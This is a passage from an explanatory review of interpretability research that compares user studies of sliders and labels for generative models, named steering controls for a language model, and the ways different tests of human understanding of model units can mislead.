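| Shapes | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
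| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On the shapes and curves, people solved more questions with the models that had higher disentanglement scores. But another common score, DCI, was 0.40 for both VAEs, even though people found the one for shapes much harder. A participant thinking aloud while using the shapes VAE found that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally, whereas the VAE for curves had separate sliders for the line's slope and height.

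Ten students also thought aloud while using three of the digit models. All ten found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the autoencoder. They could type their own labels next to the controls, and they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit" for the control that selected the digit. On average, only one in five could name an autoencoder slider.

Students who understood the sliders knew which ones to move and in which direction. The others tried one slider after another and watched the percentage, which one student found easy enough to do while holding a conversation. People can therefore solve some questions without understanding the model. However, trial and error was inefficient, and people improved most consistently from question to question with the more understandable models, which suggests they were learning what the controls did.

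A model that can draw fewer different images might also be easier to match by luck. Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately than the plain β-TCVAE, so it could probably draw a wider variety of images, yet people still did better with it.

The semi-supervised model's advantage over the autoencoder may be larger than the difference in scores, because the digit results leave out anyone who solved none of the seven questions. With ten latent numbers, people solved 35% of the questions with the autoencoder and 71% with the semi-supervised model. But the researchers kept only 42% of the people who tried the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the semi-supervised model.

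### When guessing a value is misleading

Ross and colleagues compared their task with a simpler one, in which people saw a single output and guessed whether one latent number was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either examples of each level or rows of pictures in which only that number changed.

This test did not reliably separate the models. For the curves, people who saw examples of each level were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the ground-truth model. The autoencoder's examples of high and low values varied so little that matching them was sometimes trivial. In the ground-truth model, a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks the same as one that has not moved, so people could understand the phase control perfectly and still be unable to tell high values from low ones.

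One participant described the strategy as "blind trust" in visual matching. The experiments on classifier units also ask people to match pictures, so high scores there may not show understanding either. Someone can pick the photograph that looks most like the examples without any idea of what the unit responds to.

Interactive reconstruction is harder to solve by matching alone, but it tests people on a few numbers at the model's input, not on labelled units inside it. The kitchen generator has 512 input numbers, and Ross and colleagues suspect that nobody could keep track of even 100 unless only a few mattered at a time.

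### Sliders for realistic pictures

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar task with faces from StyleGAN2. They gave people between one and ten sliders, which controlled the directions along which the faces varied most rather than the latent numbers themselves. They left out the running percentage because some people in the earlier study had relied on it alone.

Each extra slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and made the final match less accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders. Preview pictures along each slider reduced the number of actions but did not reliably make people faster or more accurate. When asked how to improve the tool, 35% of the 78 people who answered wanted labels on the sliders.

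A direction that makes sense for one kind of picture may not make sense for another, so *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds separate directions for each group of similar pictures, such as lions. Fifteen students reproduced six pictures of wild animals with these controls and the same six with sliders like those in the earlier study. The students took longer with the new controls and were about equally accurate. In both versions, they found it slightly unclear what individual controls did, especially when one control changed several features at once, and some of them suggested labels.

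Neither study tested labels, so we don't know whether they would have helped. A slider labelled "smile" might save people some trial and error, or might mislead them if it also changes the pictured person's age.

### Named sliders for text

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) did give people named controls for a language model, in a writing tool that derives its sliders from the model's internal activity. For each request, the model writes 30 answers. A program averages the activity of one layer over each answer, then finds the three directions along which these averages differ most. Another language model names each direction by comparing answers from its two ends, and the tool drops any slider whose name is too similar to another's. For an urgent message to colleagues, the names were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". Moving a slider adds that direction to the layer's activity while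 the model writes.

Sixteen people revised texts with these sliders and with ordinary written instructions, and all of them found the sliders less mentally demanding. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with instructions, and people felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in writing.

Participants may also have learned something about the model, since the names describe how its answers to a request tend to vary. But the study did not test this. When asked whether the text had changed as they expected, people gave a median rating of 5 out of 7, but it is easy to feel that way after seeing the result. Asking them to write down a prediction before moving the slider would have been a better test. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the names from the benefit of having sliders.

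An earlier project, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), let people see and change the demographic details that a chatbot had internally inferred about them. Its user study looked at whether the inferences were right and how the dashboard affected people's experience and trust. It did not aim to test whether people could predict the chatbot's answers.

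A correct label can even lead people to predict a feature's effect wrongly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a language-model feature that is strongly active at the word "primary". Someone who knew this might expect the feature to make the model write about primary colours or primary causes. When the researchers turned it up strongly, the model just repeated the word "school". The paper distinguishes features that respond to patterns in the input from features that mainly influence the output.

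### Comparing the yardsticks

Researchers mostly judge teaching by whether people can predict the model, and dissection by whether labels fit and interventions work. Each kind of test can give a good result for the wrong reason:

| Test | What a good result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person predicts the model's output | The person can anticipate the model | The person might have guessed the same without the explanation |
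| A program or raters compare a label with a unit's activity | The label fits the unit | The unit may contribute nothing to the output |
| A program switches units off and on | The units affect the output | People may be unable to predict the effect |
| A person predicts a unit's activity | The person recognises what activates the unit | The trials may include only extreme cases |
| A person reproduces a target | The person can control the output | The person may just follow a running score |

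Scores from different tests are not comparable, so they don't show which kind of explanation is better. In a test by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted the activity of classifier units with 92% accuracy. In a test by Yang and colleagues, people given full explanations predicted a classifier's labels with only 55% accuracy. Both tests offered two options, but Borowski and colleagues chose the clearest photographs, while Yang and colleagues made two-thirds of their trials cases that the classifier got wrong.

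Even the best available labels may be too imprecise to teach people much about a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues had online workers check labels for 200 units in two classifiers, using a sample that represented all levels of activity. Labels from the best of five methods had an average correlation of 0.19 with the units' activity, which means they accounted for less than 4% of its variation. The workers' mistakes probably lowered the correlation, but someone who memorised such labels would still usually predict the units' activity poorly.

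Neither these researchers nor those who tested teaching by example gave one group chosen examples and another group labelled units from the same model, and then asked both groups the same questions.

### Two people and one church generator

Suppose Ana and Ben are studying a generator of church pictures that never draws a door on a tree. Ana sees chosen pictures. Ben gets a list of units with labels such as "door", "tree" and "building", and the units' feature maps for a few pictures.

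It is hard to show with pictures that a generator never does something. Suppose Ana thinks the real generator, which never draws doors on trees, is as likely as a rival that draws them on 5% of trees. She would need to see 58 trees without doors to raise her posterior probability for the real generator to 0.95. If the rival draws doors on 30% of trees with thick trunks, a teacher could show her only those, and nine would be enough. But the teacher must choose the trees by their trunks, without regard to doors, because anyone could pick nine trees without doors from the rival's pictures too.

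Ana can now correctly predict that the next thousand church images will have no doors on trees, but most people would predict this without a lesson because they know that trees don't have doors. A better test of what she has learned would be to ask her about something peculiar to the generator, such as the watermark-like text that Bau and colleagues found in some generated churches.

Ben knows which units tend to be active where doors and trees appear, but he can't learn from the labels alone which objects can occur together. If asked what will happen when the door units are forced on over a tree, he may well predict a door. With a tool that lets him switch units on, he can see that usually no door appears, as Bau and colleagues found.

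He will then know that the later layers suppress doors over trees. Ana cannot learn this from any number of ordinary pictures, because they would look the same without that suppression if the early layers never activated the door units there.

Ben can also try to remove a door from a church, which Ana can't do. But he can't learn from his labels how many of the next thousand churches will have a visible door. Ana may have a better idea, unless her teacher chose unusual pictures that misrepresent how common doors are. A fair experiment would ask people like Ana and Ben both kinds of question, and compare them with a third group who had spent the same time looking at random pictures from the generator.
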